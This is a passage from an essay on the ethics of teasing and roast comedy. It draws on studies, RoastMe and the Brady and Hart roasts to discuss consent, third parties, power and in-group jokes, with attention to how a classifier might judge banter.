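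Still, a sincere "just kidding" is weak evidence of how the target took a joke. Nearly all teasers believe they meant well (in the study with 315 teasers, all but 7.6% rated their intentions above the midpoint), so they would say much the same whether the target was amused or miserable. The statement is more useful where a definition of bullying requires intent to harm, although people who did intend harm also have a reason to say it. A model trained on speakers' own accounts of their jokes would learn the teaser's view.

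Outside readers may do better. In the last experiment, the third student's ratings did not differ significantly from the target's, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on annotators. But all three students had only just gone through the same short interview, so the observer had little private history to miss. An annotator reading Priya's group chat would not know the several years of history that its members share.

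### When a remark leaves its setting

Dan may mock Priya's bread because of the relationship they have built, and repeating his words doesn't give other people the same permission. As Maíz-Arévalo points out, Facebook users can share one another's comments, and the comments stay on record, which rarely happens with spoken conversation. A screenshot of Dan's message would keep the capitals and the chisel, but it could easily leave out Priya's reply, and it would not show that the two shared a kitchen for years.

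The audience also affects what an insult means. *What makes teasing impolite in Australian and British English* (2017) examined teasing among contestants on the 2012 Australian and British series of Big Brother, a television show that constantly films strangers living together. The housemates often objected when a tease was meant to amuse other people at the target's expense, or when the delivery was not affectionate. If someone posts Dan's message publicly so that strangers can laugh at Priya, a joke she shared with Dan is now at her expense. A model should judge the public post separately from Dan's original message, because Dan may have done nothing wrong.

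Sam, who is new to the group, can scroll back through the messages and see that the flatmates insult one another constantly, but may not notice that nobody ever mentions Priya's weight, or know why. People also bring different expectations to a group. The British housemates disliked jokes about personal characteristics or belongings, while the Australians were more likely to object when a joke excluded its target or disturbed the group. This shows that two groups who both value banter may draw the line in different places, though one series from each country is too little evidence to say much about national character.

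Strangers who watch a clip see the remark and perhaps a second or two of the target's face, and annotators often see little more. The clip may omit an earlier agreement that certain jokes were welcome, or a later apology. Annotators resemble the interviewees in Sinkeviciute (2017), *It's just a bit of cultural […] lost in translation*, Australians and Britons who had taken no part in a Big Brother joke but evaluated both the joke and the target's reaction.

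Without context, a message can seem more harmless than it is, as well as more hostile. "Lovely loaf again" is a compliment when Priya's neighbour writes it, but it is frightening when it comes from a former boyfriend who has found her new account after she blocked him twice.

### What a conversation can show

A longer stretch of conversation can give a model evidence of whether both people tease, whether the insults are getting harsher, who falls silent, and whether anyone asks for the teasing to stop. Ziems and colleagues found that this kind of information helped their classifiers detect harmful intent.

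Trading insults is useful evidence of banter only if both people are playing, because people in a real fight trade insults too. Priya's answer is reassuring because she develops Dan's joke before making one of her own, whereas "shut up, at least I have a job" would only be retaliation. If Priya sometimes mocks Dan without provocation, she probably likes the game, but if she only answers him, she may just be defending herself. One-sided teasing is a warning sign, although some people enjoy being teased and don't want to tease back.

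Escalation is harder to interpret, since friends often compete to produce the most outrageous insult. A model can compare the subjects the teaser picks with those the target jokes about. When Priya jokes about her baking and Dan teases her about it, he is keeping to a subject she chose. If he moves on to her divorce and her next message is shorter or changes the subject, he has probably gone too far.

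People leave jokes unanswered for many reasons. In one of Maíz-Arévalo's Spanish exchanges, a woman posted a photograph of herself with her new kitten, and a man replied with a link to a website of cats that look like Hitler. She had "liked" another friend's compliment a few minutes earlier but did not respond to his joke. Maíz-Arévalo suggests that the comparison might have offended her, which is plausible, but she may also have put her phone down. One unanswered joke is weak evidence of offense, but it is much stronger evidence if the target regularly answers everyone except one person.

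A request to stop is the clearest signal. People do write "stop it" while laughing, but if a model is unsure, treating the request as real does little harm, because the friends can easily return to the joke later. The absence of a request is far less informative. *Naomi Andrews and Molly Dawes discuss differences between playful and harmful teasing* (2026) recommends that teasers begin with people they have a close, positive relationship with, and that the target should feel comfortable enough to ask for the teasing to stop. A transcript shows whether Priya asked, but rarely whether she felt able to. She may be afraid of losing the group, or Dan may decide who gets the spare room, and the chat might not mention either fact.

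### When the target laughs along

All of this evidence could mislead if targets pretend not to mind, as the footballers in the study by Newman and colleagues said players sometimes do. Maíz-Arévalo's figures could reflect the same habit. In the 24 Facebook exchanges that contained mockery, 21 targets accepted it, three ignored it and none rejected it. She suggests that nobody rejected it because people who reject a joke risk looking too serious. All 21 may have been amused, but the same pressure would have produced similar figures if several were not.

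Sinkeviciute's *Everything he says to me it's like he stabs me* compares how Big Brother housemates reacted to teasing in front of the others with what they said about it backstage. She notes that people in some cultures value a humorous reaction to teasing more highly than a negative one, even if the target did take it badly. The show is an unusual setting because contestants know the public is watching and voting, but many people in an office or a changing room also have an audience they want to impress.

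One reply is that observers can often tell whether the target is enjoying the teasing. The National Communication Association, an American organisation of communication scholars, advises parents and teachers to let teasing continue if everyone involved is enjoying it, and to step in if the target looks upset. This is sensible advice for an adult who is in the room and knows the children. It helps much less with text, where observers can't see the target's expression, and it doesn't answer the objection when the target is good at hiding distress.

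Some kinds of laughter are also better evidence than others that the target enjoyed the joke. Someone can type "haha" in a second without meaning it. An inventive reply takes more effort, and it is stronger evidence still if the target brings the joke up again, unprompted, a week later. Even this can mislead, since a person who has suffered a nickname for years may learn to use it first. How the target acts over several months is harder to fake than a single reply, particularly if they begin to post less, avoid one person or leave the group.

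The objection also goes too far if it means that nobody should ever believe a laughing target. Friends would then have no way of showing that they enjoy their own banter, and a moderator would have to overrule adults about their own friendships. A better approach is to believe the laughter to the extent that the target could safely have objected. An apprentice's laughter at a manager's joke is weaker evidence of enjoyment than laughter from a friend who regularly tells Dan to shut up without any repercussions.

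When the stakes are high and a conversation is ambiguous, the best evidence may come from outside the conversation. A platform or an employer can ask the target privately, but should not ask in the group chat, where the same pressure applies. A private answer is more reliable only if the target believes the teaser will not find out.

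## Does the target's consent make a roast acceptable?

Organisers can ask the target for consent before a roast. A guest of honour who agrees, and who will get to answer back, seems to have little reason to complain about jokes they could roughly foresee. Their consent doesn't cover jokes they couldn't foresee, and it can't be given on behalf of other people the jokes may hurt, who weren't asked.

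### What makes an insult fun

*Roasting Ethics* (Anderson, 2020) starts from the puzzle that people enjoy insults at a roast even though insults are tools of injury. In *Roasting Ethics with Luvell Anderson*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Examining Ethics, the philosopher says that people use the same insults to do different things. At a formal roast, they honour the guest. Friends who roast each other are usually strengthening the friendship, and Anderson has an aunt who talks to practically everyone this way. Other people roast strangers without their knowledge. Anderson remembers a YouTube comedian who filmed himself mocking people in places such as a shopping mall, using them only to make viewers laugh.

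Anderson rejects the most familiar defence of roast jokes, which he calls the "talking shit" view. On this view, the speaker is only joking, so anyone who feels attacked has misunderstood and has only themselves to blame. He objects that this treats comedy as separate from the rest of society, when what people say on stage affects what happens elsewhere.

Anderson's own answer is that a successful roast draws attention away from a joke's content and towards how the comedian built and delivered it. The content has to be so ridiculous that nobody wonders whether it is true, and the timing and intonation have to be right. If a speaker tells a retiring football coach that the council had registered his defence as a public footpath, the guests enjoy the comparison. If the speaker says instead that the coach's drinking cost the team a cup, they start to wonder whether it did. When attention stays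 on the content, he thinks, roasting becomes disagreeable. This may be why celebrities reading other people's lines often do worse than professional comedians.

Consent helps a roast work because a target who knows the conventions is more likely to hear an insult as a performance. But an audience can admire how a joke is constructed while its target hears only the content, and the mall videos could amuse viewers even though the targets had not consented. Anderson told the podcast that he had not worked out how a roast's success relates to its ethics.

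David Shoemaker's book *Wisecracks* (2024) defends a good deal of morally questionable humour, but mainly the kind that friends and relatives improvise. He argues that such wisecracks, unlike scripted comedy, help people find something funny in tragedy and carry on. This argument gives less support to televised roasts, because teams of writers prepare them for an audience of strangers.

On another view, consent matters less than what a joke expresses. Gaut and Benatar both think a bad attitude in the teller is grounds for criticism, and a target's agreement to hear a contemptuous joke doesn't make it less contemptuous. A defender of roasts can reply that agreement changes what the insult expresses, since insulting a guest who has asked to be insulted is a way of honouring them. That seems right for jokes about the guest, but it is much less convincing for a joke about someone else, whom nobody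 in the room is honouring.

### RoastMe, where people volunteer

Reddit's RoastMe forum, which hosts online roasts, asks for unusually explicit consent. *Quid rides?* (Dynel and Poppi, 2019) describes the rules. Targets must be adults and must display the forum's name in their photographs. Commenters should try to make an audience laugh without "hating" or "bullying", and moderators monitor their comments. The forum opened in April 2015 and had more than 1.7 million subscribers by December 2019.

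The sign makes it harder to submit a photograph of an unsuspecting colleague, but it cannot show whether friends pressured the person into posting or what they expected to hear.

Dynel and Poppi took the 250 most popular roasts and sorted them by what commenters could use in the photograph. They discarded 15 because they disagreed on how to classify them, which left 235. In 106 of these the person had no striking feature, and in 68 the person posed with props, such as a Donald Trump hat and poster. The other 61 people had a striking physical feature, which in seven cases was a visible disability or illness. They then chose ten roasts of each kind, treating disability and illness as a separate group, and examined the ten most popular insults in each roast.

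| Person in the photograph | Insults examined | About the striking feature | About a trait with no basis in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No striking feature | 100 | not applicable | 36 |
| Unusual appearance | 100 | 80 | 17 |
| Visible disability or illness | 100 | 62 | 21 |
| Props | 100 | 54 | 47 |

The people who posed with props had more or less suggested what to joke about, but 46 of the 100 insults were about something else. One man posed with curling equipment and two boxes of fibre cereal, but commenters mocked his size and haircut. Of the 121 insults about invented traits, 79 were about personality, which a stranger could hardly know anything about.

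Dynel and Poppi suggest that commenters sometimes avoided disability because they recognised that the subject was taboo and might cause offence. That is possible, but commenters ignored props such as cereal even more often, and joking about those required no tact.

The researchers describe RoastMe as harmless fun, based on its rules, the posters' willingness and the way members talk about the forum. They did not ask the people in the photographs how they felt a week later. They also studied only the most popular comments on the most popular posts, but targets can still read cruel comments that get no votes. The study is therefore better evidence of what volunteers can expect people to joke about than of whether the jokes hurt.

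### Tom Brady's children

Netflix streamed the roast of Tom Brady live on 5 May 2024. Many of the jokes were about his divorce from Gisele Bündchen. Later that month, Brady told The Pivot Podcast that he had loved the jokes about himself but disliked how the roast had affected his children, and that he would not do it again.

Nobody seems to have misled Brady about what a roast was, but he underestimated how agreeing to one would affect his family. Jokes about his marriage were also about his children's parents, and the children could not respond on stage.

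Brady objected once during the show, when the comedian Jeff Ross joked about Robert Kraft, the owner of Brady's former team. Brady walked over and told Ross not to say it again. He was objecting on Kraft's behalf, and the audience had already heard the joke.

### Three positions at the roast of Kevin Hart

The comedian Kevin Hart had hosted the Brady roast (Richards and Hudspeth, 2026, *Inside Netflix's Wild, Celebrity-Packed Roast of Kevin Hart*), so he knew the format well before he was roasted himself. The comedian Shane Gillis hosted Hart's roast on 10 May 2026 at the Kia Forum in Inglewood, California.

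Hart had agreed to be the target. The performers joked about his height and a past affair, and he laughed throughout. TheGrio's *'Sad for the culture'* (2026) quotes a video from soon afterwards in which he described a roast as "relentless jokes of no consequence" and told people to leave their feelings at the door.

Hart's defence became narrower on 26 May, when he went on the radio show The Breakfast Club and discussed a joke about George Floyd. According to theGrio's *Kevin Hart addresses criticism over George Floyd roast joke* (2026), he conceded that it "wasn't a tasteful joke to our culture", but said that people who watch roasts understand why comedians tell such jokes. He asked people to leave him out of it because he had not told the joke, but he also said that his job had been to produce a successful roast. Hart could waive any complaint about jokes at his own expense, but as a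 producer he had some responsibility for jokes about other people.

Sheryl Underwood, a comedian and former television host, was one of the roasters. Her husband died by suicide in 1990, three years after they married. Us Weekly's *What Happened to Sheryl Underwood's Husband?* reports that she said in 2018 that the pain "doesn't go away". At the roast, Gillis and the comedian Tony Hinchcliffe joked about her husband's death. Hinchcliffe said he had sat beside her for two hours and wondered how her husband had lasted so long.

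Gillis had phoned Underwood first. In Rude Vulture's *Shane Gillis Tried To Cope With Backlash To Kevin Hart Roast*, he says she guessed the subject immediately and he told her he was willing to drop the joke. The next day he went into a meeting thinking he should drop it, but left with four more. He tried the material in Nashville, Charlotte, Austin and Boston, where audiences told him to keep it. Those audiences could judge whether the jokes were funny but could not consent to them on Underwood's behalf, and the account mentions no second call to her.

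On the night, Underwood answered with a joke about Hinchcliffe. Her public comments over the next two weeks varied:

- By 12 May she had defended the jokes. TheGrio's *'Weren't invited'* (2026) has her telling TMZ Live that political correctness sometimes doesn't fit in comedy, although the same outlet's article about Floyd's family credits the remark to a statement for The Breakfast Club.
- On 15 May Netflix's own website published an interview by Hudspeth (2026), in *Sheryl Underwood Has More to Say After The Roast of Kevin Hart*. She said the jokes were so well written that they had made her laugh. The article also announced that she would have a Netflix special in 2027, with Hart as producer.
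- On 21 May she told Entertainment Tonight that the material was "in poor taste" and that she "didn't know it was coming", as theGrio's *'It's in poor taste'* (2026) reports.

MEAWW's *Sheryl Underwood says 'people should be upset'* quotes more of that interview and shows that she knew the subject beforehand, although the last remark sounds as if nobody had warned her. Hinchcliffe had told her "where he was going", Gillis had called, and both had come "with respect", but she had not known exactly what they would say. The A.V. Club, citing Variety, reports that she also appeared on Gillis's podcast and said again that she was fine with the jokes.

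These comments are more compatible than they first appear, because a joke can be both funny and in poor taste. Underwood told Entertainment Tonight that modern roast comedians do things most people would consider tasteless "but it still makes you laugh". She may have been sincere on Netflix's website, though her forthcoming Netflix special also gave her a reason to be gracious there. How she felt afterwards is also separate from what she had agreed to, since people can forgive a joke they would have refused or regret one they had approved.

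George Floyd's family had not consented to jokes about his death. A Minneapolis police officer murdered Floyd, a Black man, in May 2020, while Floyd repeatedly said he could not breathe. Hinchcliffe ended his set by telling Hart that the Black community was proud of him and that Floyd was "looking up at us all, laughing so hard he can't breathe". Floyd's brother Terrence took "looking up" to mean that Floyd was in hell. Atlanta Black Star reports that Terrence remembered seeing Hart at the funeral and thought Hart should have responded on the spot.

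Floyd's daughter Gianna was six when he died and is now twelve. The foundation named after the two of them told TMZ that other children have bullied her at school, partly because jokes about her father's death keep appearing on so many platforms. Terrence Floyd said that it happens particularly around the anniversary of Floyd's death, which was 15 days after the roast. If that is right, these jokes have consequences, as Anderson's objection to the "only joking" defence suggests.

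The Washington Times reports that the family accused Hart of approving the joke beforehand and said he should have told Hinchcliffe to avoid the subject. The second complaint applies even if Hart didn't approve the joke, because Hinchcliffe had already used Floyd's name in a joke at the Brady roast, which gave the organisers good reason to expect another. Mediaite's *Kevin Hart Defends 'Kill Tony' Comic's Controversial George Floyd Roast Joke* quotes Hart saying he "wasn't shocked" and telling people to look at that earlier show. He meant this as a defence, but if he expected such a joke, he could have ruled it out beforehand.

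Hart called Stephen Jackson, one of Floyd's closest friends, after the show. By Hart's account, Jackson said he understood. The call may have been kind, but it came after the joke, and Jackson could not give permission on behalf of Floyd's daughter.

### Testing a yes

A target's agreement can be real and still be weak evidence that a roast is acceptable. Someone organising or judging a roast can ask more specific questions: who agreed, to which subjects, how much they knew, what chance they had to change their mind, and what they stood to lose by refusing.

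Whether the target consented depends on who the target is. Hart and Underwood each agreed only for themselves. Underwood's agreement carries special weight because she was the widow, but her late husband's parents or siblings, if they are alive, may feel differently. Hinchcliffe addressed the Floyd joke to Hart, so an annotator asked "Did the target consent?" would have to ask whether the target was Hart or Floyd.

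Consent also needs to specify subjects. A guest may welcome any joke about his baldness but none about his sister's illness, and he may not think to mention the illness unless somebody asks. The example of the curling enthusiast on RoastMe shows that offering people one subject does not keep them to it, so a list of forbidden subjects is safer than a list of suggestions.

It is harder to say how much a target needs to know. Showing Underwood the full script would have fully informed her, but it would also have spoiled the surprise, and she told Hudspeth that performers are nervous because nobody knows what the others will ad-lib. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the subject and general angle, and to ask again if the material grows. Gillis had phoned about a single joke, but he said the jokes about Underwood's husband had become his "entire set".

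Targets can easily withdraw before a show, but hardly at all during a live broadcast. Brady could rebuke Ross, but he could not undo the joke. A RoastMe poster can delete their photograph, but copies of some roasts remain on other social media. A private party has an advantage because a host who sees that the guest is upset can stop the next speaker.

Refusing is harder for some people than for others. Black America Web's *Joke's On You* (2026) reports that Hart phoned the comedian Wanda Sykes before he announced the roast and told her that taking part would be good for her upcoming special. She said no. Sykes already had a special on Netflix and didn't need the roast, but a less established comedian might not feel able to refuse. Underwood said that after the roast she was "being rediscovered", so the rewards can be real. A reward doesn't show that anyone pressured her, but it does make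 saying no harder. The pressure may be worse in an office, where a junior employee learns that the manager has already booked a room for the roast.

A model that judges jokes could try to answer each of these questions from a conversation. It should be able to answer "unknown", because a transcript can leave out relevant evidence. A transcript of the Hart roast, for example, contains Underwood's comeback but not the phone call.

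### People who agreed to nothing

Even full consent from the guest doesn't cover third parties. Requiring permission from everyone a joke mentions would be absurd, since nobody could then joke about a former boss or an ex-husband. A better test is how badly the joke could hurt the third party, whether the speaker could have foreseen it, and whether the joke needs that person at all. A stingy uncle mentioned in a birthday roast may be embarrassed for an evening, whereas Floyd's daughter faces bullying about her father's murder. In The Daily Beast's *Trevor Noah Nails Number One Problem With Kevin Hart Roast*, the comedian Trevor Noah said he couldn't see what connected Floyd to Hart.

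Some people defended the roast by pointing to tradition. Chad Deshawn, a podcast host whom theGrio quotes, wrote that Black children in the 1980s and 1990s roasted one another about their mothers, fathers and even dead grandparents. But a child who heard a joke about a dead grandparent in those exchanges was playing too and could reply, while Gianna Floyd was not taking part in the roast.

Third parties can also have different complaints. Chelsea Handler, another of the roasters, accepted that Underwood might be fine with the suicide jokes but said she found them disgusting. She objects to what the jokes express, and that can be a fair criticism of the comedians. It does not show that they wronged Underwood, and Benatar's objection to ruling out a joke because it offends someone applies to onlookers too. Bullying at school is a much stronger reason to hold back than onlookers' offence.

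Groups present a further problem because nobody can consent for all of their members. Noah observed that the Black comedians joked about the people present, while many of the white comedians joked about Black people in general. Hart laughed, but he could not consent for other Black Americans, who disagreed about the jokes. For example, Gillis said that Hart was so short that someone would have to lynch him from a bonsai tree. Noah thought the joke could be construed as racist and was also extremely funny, while Underwood included it among the jokes that people should be upset about.

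The same problem arises on RoastMe, where one insult that Dynel and Poppi discuss imagines an Asian woman as a sex worker. She had volunteered to be mocked, but the stereotype is also about Asian women who had not.

Consent isn't always necessary either. A cartoonist does not ask a president's permission, and Benatar's tyrant has no moral complaint about his subjects' jokes. If satire required consent, the people who most deserve to be satirized could forbid it. A joke about the police officer who murdered Floyd would not need the officer's agreement, even though it drew on the same death. This exemption from consent covers only what people do with their power, so it would not justify mocking a president's sick child.

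Ordinary banter usually starts without permission as well, as Dan's joke about the chisel did.

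## Does it matter who holds the power?

Satirists can joke about a president without permission, but few people would give a president the same freedom to joke about a cleaner. The usual advice to comedians is therefore to punch up, at people with more power than they have, and not down.

The advice rests on two claims. The first is that jokes about people with less power than the speaker hurt more. The cleaner may be unable to answer back, and she may wonder whether the joke means her job is at risk. The second is that such jokes are more wrong, because the speaker takes advantage of someone who can't easily object, or adds to a disadvantage she already has. Either claim can be true of a joke without the other. A joke may hurt Benatar's tyrant more than it would hurt any of his subjects, and still not wrong him. A cleaner who thinks the president is a fool may shrug off his joke, but he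 has still used his position to get a room to laugh at her.

Experiments can test whether jokes hurt more when the target has less power than the joker. They can't settle whether such jokes are more wrong, but they can test some of the facts people rely on to argue that they are.

### How rank changes jokes

People with less power tend to tease more carefully. In *Teasing in hierarchical and intimate relations* (1998), Keltner and colleagues analysed teasing between romantic partners and within a fraternity, a men's student society in which new members rank below established ones. They built on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that people try to protect their "face", the dignity they claim in front of others. A tease threatens the target's face, but the teaser can soften the threat by showing that the tease is playful. Low-status fraternity members teased more gently than high-status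 members, and satisfied partners teased more gently than dissatisfied ones.

A new member of a group can expect trouble for teasing too harshly, but a senior member usually gets none, so the harshest teasing may well come from senior members. People also tease gently out of affection, as the couples did. When one man teases another gently, a model can't determine from the wording whether he is fond of the target or afraid of him.

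Power may also change how people judge an offensive joke. In *The impact of social power on the evaluation of offensive jokes*, Knegtmans, van Dijk and colleagues (2018) asked students at a Dutch university to write about a time they had power over someone or a time someone had power over them. The students then rated jokes about disability, ethnicity and gender from 1 to 7. The first experiment had 89 students and 21 jokes, and the second had 164 students and 12 jokes.

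| Average rating | First experiment, recalled having power | First experiment, recalled lacking it | Second experiment, recalled having power | Second experiment, recalled lacking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 3.59 | 4.34 | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| Funny | 3.38 | 2.92 | 3.76 | 3.35 |
| Willing to tell the joke | 2.60 | 2.25 | 3.30 | 2.95 |

The differences in inappropriateness and funniness were statistically significant in both experiments, but the differences in willingness to tell the jokes were not. In the first experiment, students who had recalled having power also found the jokes less offensive (3.35 against 4.08). In the second, their offensiveness ratings did not differ overall and were lower only for the disability jokes, which the students as a whole found the most offensive.

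These results need some caution, partly because the writing exercise barely changed how powerful the students in the second experiment felt (2.79 against 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 4). Neither experiment had a neutral group, so the difference may have arisen because remembering powerlessness made some students more sensitive, not because remembering power made others less sensitive. Neither included inoffensive jokes, so recalling power might simply make students enjoy any joke a little more. But if lasting power has the same effect, a manager is a poor judge of the joke he is about to send to his staff, and an annotator's position in life may affect the labels a model learns from.

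*You Must Be Joking!* is about lasting power, such as a leader has over a subordinate or a parent over a child. Kant and Norman start from a theory that people with more power feel more distant from people with less power than vice versa. Distance can make a severe violation seem benign, so a boss may find a joke acceptable when an employee finds it threatening. The boss may also pay less attention to the employee's feelings and so fail to notice the mistake. When the employee tells the joke, Kant and Norman expect the main danger to be boring the boss. They cite Knegtmans and colleagues in support, but in that study the students who had recalled having power found the jokes funnier.

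Kant and Norman collected no new data, but they describe a 1994 survey in which Hemmasi and colleagues asked people how they would take a sexual or sexist joke from someone of the opposite sex. People were more likely to regard the joke as sexual harassment if it came from a leader than from a coworker. This result shows how people classify a joke, not how much it hurts them. Kant and Norman also cite a more direct study of Korean workplaces, which found that humour could have negative emotional consequences for people with little power.

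A joke from a boss therefore probably hurts more than the same joke from a colleague, and there is a plausible explanation for why. But none of these studies compared how much a joke hurts when it is aimed at someone with less power with how much the same joke hurts when it is aimed at someone with more, and the claim about punching down depends on that comparison.

### Do jokes about a group loosen restraint?

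A joke can also harm people who never hear it. Ford and Ferguson (2004), in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*, proposed that humour belittling a person or group makes listeners more tolerant of discrimination. According to their prejudiced norm theory, a joke invites listeners to stop being serious and critical, and those who do so conclude that the people around them treat discrimination lightly. Listeners who are already prejudiced are the most likely to respond this way, and they then feel freer to act on their prejudice. The theory doesn't claim that jokes make unprejudiced people prejudiced. In an article for The Conversation, Ford compares a group's norms to a rubber band around acceptable behaviour, which a sexist joke stretches.

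Live Science's *Study: Sexist Humor Is No Joke* describes one of the experiments behind the theory. Men imagined belonging to a work group and read sexist jokes, serious sexist remarks or neutral jokes. They then said how much they would give to a women's organisation. Men who scored higher on hostile sexism, meaning antagonism towards women, were willing to give less after the sexist jokes, but not after the serious remarks. This difference suggests that the humour, and not just the reminder of a stereotype, loosened the men's restraint.

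Ford and colleagues later ran a similar study with 101 non-Muslim Americans. Participants first read anti-Muslim jokes, serious anti-Muslim remarks or neutral jokes. They then read about a shop manager who kept a new employee away from customers because she wore a burqa, and said how bad they would feel if they had done the same. Among those who had read the anti-Muslim jokes, more prejudiced people expected to feel less bad. Prejudice made no significant difference in the other two groups.

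The theory is not quite about power, although this research is often used to support the rule against punching down. Ford argues that jokes loosen restraint on prejudice against groups whose acceptance is still changing, such as Muslims and gay men, because many people have mixed feelings about them. Jokes about terrorists and racists did not have this effect, since people already felt free to condemn both. In a study in Chile, *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice* (2019), Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford found that jokes about gay men made prejudice against them seem more acceptable, while jokes about politicians did not do the same for prejudice against politicians. The theory therefore predicts more damage from jokes about a gay cabinet minister's sexuality than from jokes about an imprisoned terrorist, even though the minister has much more power.

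The evidence has also become weaker. In a 2013 paper co-written by Thomae, sexist jokes seemed to make men high in hostile sexism more willing to say they would behave like the man in a date-rape scenario. McLatchie and Thomae (2023), in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, repeated one of its studies twice, registering their plans in advance. The original had 107 participants, and the repeats had 268 and 262. The effect did not appear in either repeat, and the results leaned slightly the other way. With all three studies combined, the data were about 25 times more probable if men high in hostile sexism respond to the jokes no differently from other men than if they respond as the original study suggested.

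Two problems with the study might explain the failure. The new participants rated the supposedly neutral jokes as fairly sexist, which reduced the contrast between the two sets, and the researchers did not check whether people were paying attention. McLatchie and Thomae also say that their result doesn't refute the whole theory. The findings about donations could still be right. But without better evidence, the claim that sexist jokes make some men more willing to rape is too weak to use as a reason for condemning them.

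Two other projects tested whether such jokes affect the women they are about. In *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025) showed 384 people one of two clips of the American comedian Anthony Jeselnik, each a little over a minute long. In one he mocked women and joked about rape, and in the other he joked about babies on planes. The sexist clip did not make men or women more inclined to endorse benevolent sexism, the apparently kind view that women need men's protection. Among people who saw the sexist clip, women were 0.37 standard deviations less interested than men in leading a group task. There was no such gap among those who saw the other clip. However, the difference in interest between women who saw the sexist clip and women who saw the other one narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052).

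The second project, *Just a joke?*, reports four experiments on how women did in tests with numbers and figures after watching stand-up. In two, women who had watched sexist comedy did worse, and the other two had mixed results. The overall effect was small, at 0.27 standard deviations. These findings suggest that even a minute or so of sexist comedy may do women some harm. They don't show that jokes about people with less power hurt more than jokes about people with more, because neither project tested how men react to comparable jokes about men.

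The argument that punching down is more wrong doesn't depend on any of these experiments. Gaut and Benatar can object to a joke because it expresses contempt for people who already get plenty of it, whether or not hearing the joke makes anyone give less to charity.

### Jokes from inside the group

People judge a joke about a group more kindly when the speaker belongs to it. Thai, Borgella and Sanchez tested this in three studies in *It's Only Funny If We Say It*. In the first, people saw a Facebook profile of a gay or a straight man who had posted a joke about gay people. They found the joke funnier, less offensive and more acceptable when the man was gay. In the second, the joke was about Asian people and the man was Asian, Black or white, and people again preferred it from the Asian man. In the third, people said in general terms who may joke about whom, and they again favored members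 of the group for jokes about gender, race and sexual orientation.

In the second study, the speaker had to belong to the group that the joke was about. Belonging to another minority did not give the Black man the same freedom as the Asian man, even though Black Americans have had less power than white Americans. This is a problem for the idea that this permission comes from having little power.

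*Was that joke funny or offensive?*, by Thai and Borgella in The Conversation, illustrates the finding with Shane Gillis, who later hosted the Hart roast. The American sketch show Saturday Night Live hired Gillis in September 2019 and fired him a week later over jokes about Asian and gay people. It kept Bowen Yang, another new performer, who is Asian and gay and jokes about both groups. Thai and Borgella suggest that audiences assume a member of a group doesn't want to harm it. People may instead allow members more freedom whatever their motives. The two explanations would lead a model to different verdicts on a gay man who plainly despises other gay men. If his membership matters only as evidence of good intentions, his contempt outweighs it.

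Reclaimed insults are the clearest case of words that only members of a group may use. Outsiders used these words to degrade the group, and its members have adopted them as a proud name or a rude endearment. When a gay man greets an old friend with "queer", for example, both of them know how strangers have used the word, and his warmth shows that it has lost some of its power over them. A straight colleague who copies the greeting can't express the same thing, because the word was never aimed at him. Even if he means well, he may sound like the people who used to shout it.

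The history between two people is better evidence of whether an anti-gay slur is banter or abuse than the word itself or the speaker's claim to be gay. Some gay people dislike hearing the word from anyone, particularly if they grew up hearing it as a threat, and one gay man can use it to humiliate another. A filter that removes the word would also delete it when friends use it as a greeting, which penalises people the filter should protect. If a model instead allowed the word from anyone who claimed to be gay, abusers could easily lie.

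A joke from inside a group can also reach listeners who take it the wrong way. In an interview cited in Ford's article, the comedian Dave Chappelle, who is Black, described filming a sketch where he played a pixie in blackface to mock the stereotype. A white person on the set laughed in a way that made Chappelle think the person was laughing at him. In 1970s research on viewers of the television comedy All in the Family, less prejudiced viewers thought the show was making fun of its bigoted main character, Archie Bunker, while more prejudiced viewers enjoyed it for making fun of the people he insulted.

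*Subversive or sexist*, a University of Texas thesis, tested this on 238 people using recordings of jokes about gender, digitally altered to sound like a man or a woman. Some jokes disparaged women, and others were meant to undermine sexism. People high in hostile sexism were more likely to mistake the subversive jokes for disparaging ones. They also rated male speakers as more likeable and less sexist than female speakers. So when a woman mocks sexism, the people she is mocking may be the least likely to give her the benefit of the doubt.

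### Which power counts?

Critics of the rule against punching down object that power takes several forms, including money, rank, popularity, physical strength, and a good chance of having one's complaints believed. A person may have plenty of one and little of another. *You Must Be Joking!* mentions leaders, parents, senior colleagues, and members of the dominant gender or culture, and one conversation may include several of these people. Kevin Hart was among the most powerful people at his own roast, but the joke about lynching him drew on the killing of Black Americans.

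A good reply is to ask which kind of power the joke involves. A joke about a billionaire's tax arrangements punches up, but one about his stammer doesn't, because money doesn't cure a stammer and other people who stammer may hear the joke too. The subject of the joke often shows which kind of power is relevant, so nobody has to add up the billionaire's advantages and disadvantages. This doesn't always work, since some jokes have two subjects.

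Rank in a room can also differ from rank in society. Men as a group may have more power than women, but a male trainee on a ward run by women has very little. Someone who considers only society will think almost any joke about him is harmless. Considering only the ward is also a mistake, because a joke about a female consultant's looks might bother her despite her seniority. Rank in the room determines whether the target can object safely, while a group's position in society affects how often its members hear the same joke elsewhere and whether it feeds a prejudice that loses them jobs or puts them in danger.

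Another objection is that the rule patronises the people it protects. If people in an office tease everyone except the man who uses a wheelchair, he may reasonably conclude that they don't think of him as one of them. The rule also lets other people decide what he can bear. Avoiding every joke about difference may also make it harder for groups to get along. *Cracking wise to break the ice*, a review of research on racial humour, suggests that such humour might sometimes ease the anxiety people feel when talking to someone of another race, although this is a proposal for research, not an established benefit.

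This objection is strong against a rule that makes whole groups off limits, but weaker against one that asks for better evidence before joking about people with less power. The man's colleagues can tease him about his terrible music like anybody else, and if he makes jokes about his wheelchair and enjoys theirs, they have good evidence that he welcomes them. Sometimes, though, it is other people who say "he'd hate to be treated differently". Kruger and colleagues found that teasers see their own teasing more favourably than their targets do, so a teaser's confidence that a target wants to be included this way is weak evidence that he does.

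### A manager's joke

Suppose Farah runs a sales team of twelve. She is the only Muslim woman among the company's managers, and customers have sometimes asked to speak to "someone English" instead. Colin, who is white and English, has a temporary contract that ends next month, and Farah will decide whether to renew it. After a bad week she writes in the team chat: "Colin's sales figures are like Colin's chicken. No seasoning, and nobody's buying it." Nine people react with a laughing face. Colin writes, "harsh but fair".

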